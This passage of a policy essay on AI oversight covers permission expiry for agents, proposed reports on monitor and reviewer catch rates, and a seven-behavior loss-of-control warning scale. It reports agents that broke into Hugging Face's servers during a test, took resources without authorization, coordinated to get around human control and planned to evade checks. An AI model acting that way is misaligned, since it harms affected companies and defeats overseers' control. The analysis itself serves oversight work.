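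The Hugging Face break-in exposed two weaknesses in this approach. A necessary permission can still be dangerous, and a list of permissions leaves out any access a system could gain by breaking in.

An agent that starts with only the permissions it needs (least privilege) can end up with more, because permissions granted for one project often remain after it ends. Expiry dates would help. If a team grants an agent two new permissions a month and never removes any, the agent has 48 after two years. If each permission expires after six months and none are renewed, it has about 12. People might renew permissions without checking whether the agent still needs them, but any permission they forgot about would expire.

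### Handoff reports and warning levels

Companies' model reports usually describe one model at the time of its public release. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to make broader, regular reports on how far they have handed over AI research, its review and its decisions to agents. They propose that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence develop a common standard, and that outsiders check the reports.

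One of their measures is the share of planted flaws that get through the combined system of automated monitors and human reviewers. US airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff are watching. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of planted flaws and the reviewers recognize 80% of those flagged. Testing the monitors alone would suggest that 10% get through, but 28% do. Even 28% may be too low, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

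Companies would also report how long people take to review and fix a flagged problem, and how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval. They would list the decisions they reserve for people, and measure how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents. These figures would show some kinds of accumulation that no test of a single model can reveal. Governments would need the power to check the figures. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

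The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They name seven behaviors to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without authorization, pursuing unintended goals, and drifting away from good behavior over time. They then define warning levels.

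| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviors |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several studies finding the same behavior |
| 3 | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more behaviors in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm is large-scale |

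A shared scale could make warnings harder to dismiss, but this one needs clearer definitions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they also attacked another company's working servers, which suggests level 2. Arguably they showed three of the behaviors at once, since they took resources without authorization, coordinated to get around human control and planned to evade checks on their work. That would suggest level 4, depending on whether it requires one of its conditions or all of them.

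The scale also measures how AI systems behave, not what they could do if they behaved badly. Over ten years, an AI system could receive a permanent memory, a large budget and control of a power grid, and the warning level would still be 0 as long as the system did everything its owners wanted.
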